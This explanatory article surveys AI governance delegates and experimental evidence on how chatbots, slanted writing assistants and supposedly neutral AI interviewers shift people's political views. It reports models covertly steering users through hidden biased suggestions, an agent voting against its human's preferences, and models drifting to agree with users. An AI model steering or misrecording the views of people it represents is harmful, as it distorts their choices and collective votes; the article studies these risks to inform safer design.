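# How an AI that asks for your political views can change them, and how to prevent it

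## Governance delegates and the dialogues that instruct them

A governance delegate is an AI agent that votes, deliberates or advises on collective decisions on behalf of one person. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 2005 proposals for "e-democracy" software, few of which were built because no program at the time could read a policy and argue about it. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do both, and a few working delegates now exist.

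A delegate needs some account of what its person wants, and the obvious way to get one is to ask. An *elicitation dialogue* is the conversation in which the delegate, or a system serving it, asks the person for their views. A *stated attitude* is the answer a person gives to a question about a policy, which may differ from what they would say on another occasion. Few people have a settled view on every matter that comes up for a vote, so they form some of the views they give the delegate while talking to it. An *opinion shift* is the part of a change in stated attitude that the interaction with the AI caused.

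### Where people have tried or proposed them

Shareholder votes are an early candidate for AI delegates, because companies put thousands of proposals to their owners each year and hardly anyone reads them. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, control over 90% of the market for advice on these votes, according to *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, an essay by a political scientist. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing such advisers with an AI system, Proxy IQ, for $7 trillion of client assets. Proxy IQ would serve an asset manager, so it falls outside the definition above, but the essayist also built a personal delegate that fits it. The essayist wrote down a philosophy of corporate governance with help from the model Claude, then gave the delegate a shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting against the proposal, for reasons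 the essayist recognised as their own. This match is weak evidence that the delegate had picked up a view the essayist already held, because it is a single case, judged by the delegate's maker, and Claude had helped to draft the philosophy.

Members of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) hold tokens and vote on spending and rules through software on a blockchain. Turnout is low, which makes delegation attractive. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes agents on the UOMI Network that vote for token holders under predefined rules. In *Need help with AI Delegate prototype*, on the forum of Arbitrum, another blockchain network, Kirill sketched a delegate that learns from a person's written description of their preferences and from examples of proposals they liked or disliked. Some AI voters represent nobody in particular. *DAO-AI* (2025) scores its agent by how well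 it agrees with the majority, counted by tokens and by voters, and an agent could score well while misrepresenting any given member.

AI delegates for public elections are still only a proposal. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a proxy that would advise on ballot measures, ask clarifying questions when it could not confidently infer the person's position and, "far more speculatively", cast the vote. Students in a Stanford class have already run a toy legislature of such agents, and *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports that one agent voted against its human's preferences on every issue.

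The best-documented working delegates are in online deliberation, where agents argue towards a shared position. Two examples are the trial by Anthis and colleagues at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, and Habermolt, which its builders describe as the first public platform of its kind.

### Habermolt, step by step

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. At the time of writing, the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

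The process starts with a chat. The prompt instructs the model to keep the conversation casual, write one to three sentences at a time and ask one question at a time. Learning the person's values is the model's "background job". The chat has no preset questions or answer options. When the person mentions something that seems meaningful, the model calls a function that saves it to a profile, and the model alone decides what to save.

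This profile, the agent's *memory*, is a free-text document that the agent uses in every deliberation, whatever the topic. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges the memory sufficient. The user need not know that it has joined. A user can also send the agent to a specific deliberation, in which case the agent first interviews the user on that topic and updates the memory.

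When the agent joins, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences. The prompt requires a clear claim in the first sentence and the strongest reason in the second, and it forbids hedges and two-sided answers. If the profile gives no clear signal, the agent should say that it has no clear position. The agent is therefore likely to present someone who is of two minds as either decided or having no clear position.

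The agents then look for common ground. Each agent can read all the opinions and propose a consensus statement, and each ranks all the proposed statements. The Schulze method picks the winner by comparing the statements two at a time across all the rankings. If the majorities form a cycle, it favours the statement with the strongest chain of victories. The process has no rounds, so when a new statement arrives, the platform inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking and recomputes the winner. Each agent can then adjust its ranking the next time it runs.

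Users can edit everything their agent produces, including the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any proposed statement. Editing the memory changes how the agent behaves in later deliberations. If users edit nothing, their own words appear only in the chat, and a model writes or orders everything derived from them.

Habermolt's builders point to the chat as a weak spot. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a July 2026 post by Low and Duys for the Cooperative AI Foundation, illustrates this with a deliberation on whether to ban social media for people under 15. In the illustration, a parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers may do online. Low and Duys add that the agent also decides what to leave unasked and how to read a vague reply. Neither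 the post nor the full study reports an experiment in which different users got different questions, so the size of the effect on Habermolt is unknown.

Survey researchers use the word *instrument* for everything that produces the answers, including the questions, their order, the response options, the prompt and the model version. On Habermolt the instrument differs from user to user because the model improvises. Anthis and colleagues gave their agent less freedom. It opens with a fixed message that lists four spending priorities and asks how to divide a budget among them. It then asks two follow-up questions of its own choosing and ends the conversation.

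Even two questions leave room for the agent to influence someone's views. In a sample interview about AI in biological research, a person simulated by a second language model wants the money to go mainly to accountability and restrictions. The agent first asks which compliance measures would work best for holding developers accountable, which invites the speaker to build on their own case. It then asks how to keep the paperwork from slowing down urgent medical research, a drawback the speaker had not mentioned. The first question might strengthen a real person's view, and the second might weaken it.

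### Three reasons why a recorded preference changes

Suppose the parent in the social media example answers a fixed question about the ban before the interview and leans in favour. Answers to fixed questions collected before the dialogue are a person's *baseline*. After the interview, the delegate's memory lists the parent as an opponent of the ban.

The interview may have persuaded the parent. In that case, a remark about state power gave them a reason they still find convincing afterwards, and they would oppose the ban if asked the baseline question again next week. This isn't necessarily a fault. AI Frontiers' excerpt holds that education, discussion and debate create preferences, and objects to the idea that preferences already exist in people's heads for an AI to discern. Low and colleagues likewise say that a central justification for deliberation is that reasoned exchange changes people's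 views. Persuasion is a problem in an elicitation dialogue because the person came to give a view, and the record presents the result as the view they came with.

A second possibility is that the interview and the baseline question measured different things. Asking whether the ban should pass brings different *considerations* (reasons or associations that push a person towards or away from a policy) to mind than asking whether the state should run teenagers' online lives. If so, the parent worried about mental health and disliked state control all along, and would give the old answer if asked the baseline question again.

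The agent may also have recorded the answer wrongly. Suppose the parent said that a ban would be hard to enforce, and the model saved "opposes a ban". The parent's stated attitude did not change, and anyone who compares the transcript with the memory can find the mistake. On Habermolt, this kind of error can occur when the model saves the answer to memory and again when it turns that memory into an opinion.

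In practice, a consideration that a question brings to mind may become a lasting reason for someone's view, so whether a change counts as persuasion or measurement depends on when one asks again. Answers can also change when nothing has happened between the two askings, which is called *retest noise*. Habermolt has no way to tell these causes apart. Low and colleagues write that when a user edits an opinion, the platform cannot tell whether the user is correcting the agent or has changed their mind, perhaps after reading the consensus statement.

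The trial by Anthis and colleagues shows how hard it is to interpret a raw change, even in a careful study. Its 746 American participants each went through three procedures in random order, each on a randomly chosen topic in AI safety. In one procedure, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents. Participants filled in their own preferred budget before and after, and it moved by 13.9 percentage points on average. They entered the numbers themselves and did the same task both times, so neither misrecording nor a change of question can explain the movement. But budgets moved by 15.4 points in another procedure, where participants joined the discussion directly without an interview. No group filled in the budget twice without a procedure in between. The average also counts movement in any direction, so retest noise alone would push it above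 zero. The 13.9 points therefore combine the effects of the interview, the discussion and noise in unknown proportions.

### Why a shift matters more here than in casual chat

When chatting with an assistant shifts someone's view of a policy, the shift affects other people only once that person acts on it. Before then, they may think it over or hear the other side from a colleague. A delegate can act without that delay. In Kirill's design, the model decides, notifies the person and submits the vote a day later unless the person cancels, so silence counts as consent. On Habermolt, one remark in a casual chat can feed into opinions on topics the chat never covered.

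Some evidence suggests that what a delegate records affects the outcome. In 6,000 simulated deliberations, Anthis and colleagues compared each simulated person's preferred budget with the one their group adopted, on a scale where 100 means identical. The average was 74.99 when the person had a delegate in the group and 68.77 for groups on the same topic in which they had none, so having a delegate raised the score by about six points. The simulated people stated their preferences with the interview in front of them, so the delegates moved the groups towards the preferences people held after the interview, including any changes the interview had made.

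The person is often not there to object. One risk Anthis and colleagues list for their own method is that the human, absent during the arguments, cannot reconsider. For DAOs, *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes a person who trusts the agent too much, misses a change in circumstances and never passes on a new preference. The right to edit offers little protection if few people use it. Of the 91 Habermolt users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one.

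The third difference is scale. Suppose the record a delegate holds for person *i* is rᵢ = aᵢ + b + eᵢ, where aᵢ is the view the person would have given without the dialogue, b is a push the shared model gives everyone, and eᵢ is an error specific to that conversation. Across many people, the individual errors largely cancel. If they are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10 points, their average over 1,000 people has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The common push does not shrink, so if b is 2 points, it shifts the average by 2 points however many people take part. This can reverse a close yes-or-no vote. If the same question tips two people in every hundred from no to yes, a proposal that would have lost by 49 to 51 wins by 51 to 49, and this can happen without any of them noticing anything odd about their own interview.

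A single adviser can already influence many votes. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* cites research suggesting that a recommendation from the proxy adviser ISS might swing a shareholder vote by 20 percentage points. That recommendation is public and labelled as advice. If an AI pushed people toward a view in thousands of private interviews, the results would look like thousands of separate opinions.

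Habermolt offers a first sign of this sameness. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions within a deliberation were, using cosine similarity. This measure compares numerical representations of two texts and approaches 1 as they become more alike. The 766 opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, while the 33 that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all the agents had a substantial memory. Opinions written from longer memories were, if anything, slightly more alike. Opinions from agents hosted elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were no more varied, averaging 0.747.

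Low and colleagues suggest that the model's own leanings on a topic were coming through in place of what the agent knew about its user. That is plausible, but opinions can be worded alike and still be accurate, and the comparison group is small, at 33 opinions. The users who completed an interview may also differ from the rest, or may have chosen topics on which people disagree more. The result concerns how the agent writes opinions and does not show whether the interviews influenced anyone's views. It is still evidence against the simplest remedy, interviewing people less, because a delegate that knows little about its person has to fill the gaps, and the most readily available source is the model's *default stance*, the position it takes on an issue when it has no information about the person it speaks for.

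## How far models with a political leaning move their users

How much a model's default stance matters in an elicitation dialogue depends on how easily it changes the views of the person answering. Researchers have mostly studied this with models they had deliberately made to favor one political side. The models in the experiments below acted as persuaders, discussion partners or writing assistants, and none acted as a governance delegate. The results still give a rough idea of how much a conversation with a model can change a person's political views.

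### Chatbots that campaign

In late summer 2024, Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 US citizens to rate their candidate preference on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Nature published the study in December 2025. In an accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain that the researchers told the chatbot to stay respectful and factual and to fit its case to the person's stated preferences. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

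Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards Trump on a rating scale, and Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Chatbots that agreed with the person had little effect. Few people changed how they planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, told Science News that people felt warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, though this is a different unit from points on a rating scale.

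Lin and colleagues found larger shifts in Canada and Poland. Before the 2025 elections there, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles had similar conversations, and a chatbot arguing for the candidate they liked less moved them by roughly 10 points. The largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. People who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, according to the same article.

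A plausible explanation is that Americans had spent years forming a view of Trump, while few people in Massachusetts had given much thought to psychedelics. This is an inference, because the experiments also differed in country, date and scale. Delegates deal mostly with shareholder proposals, spending requests and other matters on which their people have no long-held view. If the inference holds, ten points would be a better guide than four to what a persuader could do on those matters.

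### What makes the conversation work

A companion study in Science, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes conversational AI persuasive. UK adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The preprint reports 76,977 participants and the Science version 42,357, presumably because many people took part more than once.

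The average set-up moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed.

How the model argued mattered more than whether it had personal information about the participant. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence shifted views by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average. This is mildly reassuring about delegates, which by design have a lot of information about the people they serve.

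One of the tested strategies, deep canvassing, resembles an interview. A campaigner asks people about their own experiences and listens without judging. Models told to use this strategy persuaded people less than models simply told to be persuasive. This suggests that language models change people's views less by asking than by telling, although deep canvassing still aims to lead the person to a particular conclusion.

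Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with a model to a 200-word persuasive message written by one. The conversations moved people 2.94 points more than the message for GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.60 points more for GPT-4.5 (52% more), which implies that the message alone moved them about seven points. Designers of an elicitation dialogue should therefore worry about a one-sided paragraph of background as well as the chat that follows.

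A much smaller experiment appears at first to contradict this. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues assigned each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversial topics and measured their opinions before and after a session of at least ten minutes. Two groups debated GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to begin on the opposite side from the participant. In one of these groups, the model also had the participant's demographic details, general opinions and written argument. The control group received a written statement of the opposing view and could search the web.

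Opinions in the control group changed by 0.75 points on a five-point scale. They changed by 0.12 points more with the standard chatbot and 0.18 more with the personalised one, but neither difference was statistically significant. This supports the claim that debating had no detectable effect beyond that of reading a counter-argument, which is narrower than Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that human opinions barely shifted. Their measure, like the budget measure in the trial by Anthis and colleagues, also ignores the direction of change, so it combines shifts towards the chatbot's position, shifts away from it, and random variation in people's answers when they are asked again.

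The experiment was also too small to detect the difference the larger study found. On a scale from one to five, 0.12 points is about 3% of the range, which matches the three-point advantage of chat over text among the British participants. With just over 80 people per group, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.12 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. (The paper's group sizes add up to 249, although it gives the final sample as 259.) The two studies are compatible, and the larger one deserves more weight.

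### AI against skilled human persuaders

Comparing AI with good human persuaders makes it easier to judge whether ten points is a lot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated one of ten UK policy stances, chatted by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated the stance again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each shift with that of people who had chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political, to remove any change that chatting alone would have produced.

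Ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points. Professional canvassers, who had typically held some 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved them by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3 after choosing the issues themselves and preparing for about eight hours. The AI models averaged 13.9 points across the first two experiments. Forty-three of the debaters then spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. They reached 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement.

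The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The accuracy of those claims made little difference. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of what they read that was false.

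The slowed-down AI is the most useful comparison for anyone building an elicitation dialogue, because its messages were not much longer than the one to three sentences that Habermolt's interviewer writes at a time. It still moved people by nearly ten points, so short messages do not make a conversation harmless if the model is arguing for a position. Using fewer facts does not make it harmless either. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation to the debaters' arguments, a rise of 54%, so they had been making only about three before, and they still moved people by eight points.

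When a delegate casts a yes-or-no vote, the number of people who switch sides matters more than the average shift. Of the participants who opposed a stance at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. Some of these people probably started near the midpoint and might have crossed it if asked again without any persuasion. The 16.5-point gap between AI and human persuaders is therefore stronger evidence of persuasion than the 48% figure.

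The fourth experiment tested whether the conversations changed behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. The conversations did affect what people did, although the stakes were small and participants made their choice immediately afterwards.

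### What is left months later

Most of the shift in users' views fades within a month. Vargiu and Nai report that roughly a third of the effect in the US election experiment remained after that time. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from their comparison with expert humans the same questions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Of those in the attitude experiments, 2,782 answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants chose again about four and a half months later. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance,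 but people who had talked to an AI were as likely to answer as people who had talked to a human. The AI's remaining effect on attitudes suggests that participants had not merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

Fading is mostly good for someone who had one odd conversation with a chatbot, but it creates a further problem for a delegate, which records the answer when the shift is largest. For example, a persuasive conversation might raise a person's support for a proposal from 40 to 53 out of 100, and the delegate saves "supports the proposal". Ten months later, the person's support has fallen back to about 42 and they would vote no, but the saved answer is unchanged. If the delegate acts on it, it votes against the view the person holds now and held before the conversation.

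None of these experiments involved repeated conversations on the same subject with an AI that the person relies on. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as an open question, since each conversation might renew or add to the effect. A delegate that checks in before every vote would have repeated conversations of this kind with its user.

### Writing assistants with a hidden slant

Unlike a chatbot that openly campaigns for one side, a writing assistant can push an opinion while appearing only to save typing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in a mock-up of an online forum. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that offered to continue their text whenever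 they paused. For half of this group, the software gave the model a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good, and for the other half, a hidden instruction to argue that it is bad.

People who wrote with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the negative assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. In a later survey of their own opinions, 35% of the control group said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had written with the positive assistant. The two assistants shifted opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small effects.

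Laziness explains only part of the result. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and took 11.5% entirely from the model. The assistant had the most influence on the posts of people who rushed, but it also influenced those of people who took four to six minutes.

Few people noticed the assistant's political leaning. Its suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of the people it agreed with and 30% of those it disagreed with. Even when it disagreed with them, more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Asking people is therefore a poor way to check whether an AI has steered them.

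Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because they feared that people who had stated a view would feel bound to stick to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had thought beforehand, and the answers leaned towards the assistant's side by 14% of a standard deviation. Assignment was random, so the groups should have started out alike. Most likely, the assistant had also influenced people's memory of their earlier view. A delegate therefore cannot make up for a missing baseline by asking its person afterwards what they used to think.

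In March 2026 *Science Advances* published a larger test, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech. Its preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an assistant whose suggestions leaned one way. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. These are more divisive than the value of social media, which Jakesch and colleagues chose partly because few people have entrenched views on it.

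*Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a page on the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that people's views shifted by about half a point on a scale from one to five. This is the best available figure, but it needs checking against the paper before anyone relies on it. If correct, it equals about 12 points on a 100-point scale, as much as the AI persuaders achieved by arguing openly. The page also reports that people's views shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text.

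Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the slanted suggestions changed people's opinions more than showing them arguments written in advance. The researchers also told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, and neither warning prevented the shift. A notice that the AI may be biased is probably the easiest safeguard for a delegate's builder to add, but it did not work in the one setting where researchers have tried it. These experiments did not test a warning in an interview, where people may be more or less alert.

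The researchers attribute the effect to users writing the slanted view themselves, since people tend to bring their attitudes into line with what they have written. Jakesch and colleagues had proposed something similar, based on self-perception theory, which holds that people without a firm opinion infer one from their own behaviour. They could not establish the mechanism, but they noted that the assistant influenced people from the first sentence, whereas a good argument should have worked gradually. If this explanation is right, a delegate that drafts an opinion in its person's name and asks for approval may carry the same risk. A Habermolt user who edits the agent's draft is in much the same position as a participant who accepts half a suggested sentence.

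### Models that nobody has told to take a side

Most people use chatbots that have no instruction to promote anything, and a well-meaning builder wouldn't give a delegate one either. These are the models we have the least evidence about. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model can hold opinions by accident, and that these may vary with the user, the product and the context. But in their own study, the researchers chose which side the assistant would favor, and judges found that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported that side. A model with no instructions would presumably favor one side less consistently.

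Hackenburg and colleagues write that everyday exchanges with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views. They cite *Hidden Persuaders* by Potter and colleagues (2024) and a preprint by Yousefi and Madsen on chatbots not prompted to persuade. They give no effect sizes, so readers can't tell from this claim whether the shifts are closer to one point or ten.

A model with no position of its own may also adopt the user's. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o changed its position much more than the human participants did. The standard chatbot shifted by 1.2 points on the five-point scale and the personalised one by nearly 1.5, mostly towards the participant's position, even though the researchers had told both to begin by arguing the opposite. More than half of the participants rated the model at or above the midpoint of a scale for being overly agreeable. A model with no position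 to defend would probably shift towards the user's sooner.

Being agreed with seems to change people less than being argued with. In the US election experiment, chatbots on a person's own side strengthened their support only slightly. An agreeable interviewer might harden opinions a little without reversing them. The harm could be greater for someone who is undecided and mentions one side first, because a model that agrees with the first view they mention gives them a reason to stop considering the other side. No experiment described here tested that.

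### From persuaders to interviewers

The studies use different scales and comparison groups, so the figures below do not form a ranking.

| Study | Role of the model | People | Compared with | Shift straight afterwards | Shift later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, United States, via Science News | Persuader | 2,306 | Own earlier rating | Almost 4 points of 100 for Harris voters, about 2.3 for Trump voters | About a third after a month |
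| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland, via Science News | Persuader | 1,530 and 2,118 | Own earlier rating | Roughly 10 points of 100 | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Persuader | 76,977 (preprint) or 42,357 (Science) | No persuasive chat | 9.4 points of 100 on average | 36–42% after a month, for GPT-4o |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Persuader | 6,923, including the donation experiment | Chat on a non-political topic | 13.9 points of 100 in the first two experiments | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
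| Jiang and colleagues | Discussion partner | 266 | Reading an opposing text | 0.12 and 0.18 of a point more on a five-point scale, neither significant | Not measured |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Writing assistant | 1,506 | Writing unaided | 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations | Not measured |
| *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* | Writing assistant | 2,582 | Pre-written arguments, among others | About 0.5 on a scale of 1 to 5, according to Particle.news | – |

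The persuasion figures are closer to an upper bound than to an estimate of how far an AI interviewer would move people. The researchers gave their models a conclusion to argue for and, in the 2026 experiments, the most effective known strategy for arguing it. An interviewer has no conclusion to argue for and little reason to make dozens of factual claims. If its questions push people at all, they may push some towards a proposal and others away from it, whereas a persuader pushes everyone the same way.

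The settings favoured persuasion too. In the 2025 study, the researchers chose the first ten issues partly because public support for them was moderate, which left room to move opinion in either direction. In the 2026 study, the debaters picked the stances they expected to argue best. Participants were paid and talked for about 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would tolerate long, fact-heavy political discussions outside a survey. Someone briefing a delegate between other tasks may spend two minutes on it.

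The bound is not strict. Participants in the US election experiment knew the chatbot would try to win them over, while someone talking to their own delegate expects help and has little reason to be on guard. Results for writing assistants suggest that people can fail to notice this kind of influence at all. The persuasion studies also asked the same question before and after, so their figures leave out any change caused by an interviewer wording the question differently from the baseline.

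An AI interviewer that moved users by only two points rather than ten could still reverse a close vote if it always moved them in the same direction. Testing whether real interviewers do this requires experiments in which the AI only asks questions and is told to stay neutral.

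## What happens when an AI interviewer is told to stay neutral

*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such a test. It reports a survey experiment in the United States in which the AI was an interviewer with no side to argue for. The paper is a preliminary draft from June 2025. Its project page still lists it as a working paper, but names Kennedy, Litman and colleagues as authors.

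### Five versions of one survey

In December 2024, the researchers recruited 2,243 Americans from an online panel and paid them $3 each. The survey used two policy questions from Pew Research Center, each with seven possible answers. One asked how far people agreed that undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the country legally "if certain requirements are met". The other asked whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the United States.

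The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five groups:

- The control group answered the two policy questions.
- The fixed-question group also typed an answer to "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" after each one.
- The interview-after group answered each policy question and then discussed it with the AI.
- The interview-first group discussed each issue with the AI and then answered the policy question.
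- The interview-only group had the discussions without the policy questions.

Everyone then answered some questions about politics and personality, followed by the two policy questions, which most people had already answered once. The control group had done nothing related to immigration or tariffs in between, so the changes in their answers give an estimate of retest noise.

The AI was prompted to find out why people held their opinions, asking at most three follow-up questions, one at a time. It was not to ask leading questions or put words in people's mouths. Two other instructions are harder to reconcile with neutrality. The AI was to find out which way people leaned if they had picked the middle answer, and whether people were open to counter-arguments that might change their thinking. Someone building an AI delegate that has to cast a yes-or-no vote might well write similar instructions.

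### Which answers moved

The brackets in the table hold 95% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability under the researchers' model.

| Comparison | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Interview-first group against the three other groups that answered at this stage: average first answer, seven-point scale | 0.35 points more support (0.13 to 0.57) | No detectable difference |
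| Interview-after group against control: share who later changed their answer | 13 percentage points more (9 to 18) | 8 more (4 to 11) |
| Fixed-question group against control: share who later changed their answer | 6 percentage points more (2 to 11) | 3 more (−1 to 7) |
| Interview-after group against control: movement away from the middle answer | 0.064 points (0.007 to 0.123) | 0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |
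| Fixed-question group against control: movement away from the middle answer | 0.057 points (−0.003 to 0.114) | 0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) |

The interview-first group most resembles users of a delegate such as Habermolt, who have the conversation before recording a position. Its views on immigration shifted by the equivalent of about 6 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from about 2 to 10. The AI persuaders in the British experiments moved people by 9 to 14 points, so an interviewer told to stay neutral produced perhaps half as much movement, on one of the two issues.

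An AI that tried to persuade people on the same subject shifted their views no more than the interviewer did. Stanford University summarises a working paper, whose authors include Costello and Rand, in which 1,108 Americans talked either to an AI that used deep canvassing to reduce prejudice against undocumented immigrants or to one that asked about smartphones. The canvassing conversation raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14 standard deviations. Austin and colleagues found a shift of about 0.18 standard deviations. The two studies measured support differently and the interval around the 0.18 is wide, so this doesn't show that interviewing shifts views more than canvassing, but it does make the interviewer's effect hard to dismiss as trivial.

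The tariff result is less reliable than the immigration result because more people dropped out of the interview groups. In the control group, 97% of people completed this part of the survey, compared with 84% in the interview-first group and 89% in the interview-after group. Everyone who dropped out did so on tariffs, the second topic. The researchers blame a "next" button that appeared too early and made people think they had finished. That is plausible, but the people who stayed may have been more patient or interested than those who left.

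No type of person's views seemed especially easy to change. Of 588 comparisons by personality, party, education and similar traits, 22 gave an interval that excluded zero, fewer than the 29 or so expected by chance alone.

### How much of the movement came from the AI

Ohio State University's press release *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) says that the interview "actively shaped the opinions it was measuring" and made people's views slightly more polarised. The polarisation is real but very small. The shift of 0.064 points is equivalent to one person in 16 moving one step away from the middle while everyone else stayed put.

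The release also leaves out the fixed-question group, which moved almost as far on immigration after a single typed "why". The gap between the two groups is 0.007 points, far too small to tell from zero. On tariffs the fixed question produced about half the movement that the interview did, and that gap is also within the noise. Asking people for reasons may therefore explain most of the polarisation, whoever or whatever does the asking. (The lower limit of 0.02 for the interview on tariffs may be a misprint for 0.002, because the printed interval is oddly lopsided.)

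Another reason for caution is that the researchers had predicted a different result. In their preregistered plan, they expected AI questioning to make people's positions less extreme and their answers more consistent. They disclose in the appendix that they later reworded the question about extremity to test for polarisation. The result may still be true, but it needs replication more than a predicted result would.

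The evidence that interviews make people's answers less stable is stronger. Something about the interview changed more answers than the fixed-question group's typed "why" did. The share of answers that changed was higher in the interview-after group than in the fixed-question group, by 7 percentage points on immigration and 5 on tariffs. The researchers give no intervals for these differences, but their other intervals imply roughly 2 to 12 points for immigration and 1 to 9 for tariffs.

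The AI's choice of questions may not be what changed people's answers. The interview could ask for reasons three or more times, while the fixed version asked once, so a script with three fixed questions might have had the same effect. The interview also added several minutes before people were asked for their views again, so those who wanted to look consistent may have remembered their first answer less well. The experiment had no human interviewer, so it can't show whether an AI changes people's answers more than a person would.

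*Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* (Blumenau, 2025) tested reason-giving without an interviewer. Some people in the survey experiment gave reasons before stating their opinions on six issues in UK politics. This had very limited effects on how stable, polarised or ideologically consistent their attitudes were. Asking "why" may still be enough to polarise people who have already picked an answer, as the fixed-question group had, because they may look mainly for reasons to defend it. The British result is more relevant to the interview-first group, where it suggests that giving reasons does not fully explain the 0.35.

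One possible explanation is the way the researchers introduced the policy question. They told only the interview-first group that its members had now discussed the issue and "thought it through", and asked them to summarize their thoughts. This group also got a different opening question on the issue, which asked what they thought of the idea. Either difference could have changed the answers even if the interview itself had no effect.

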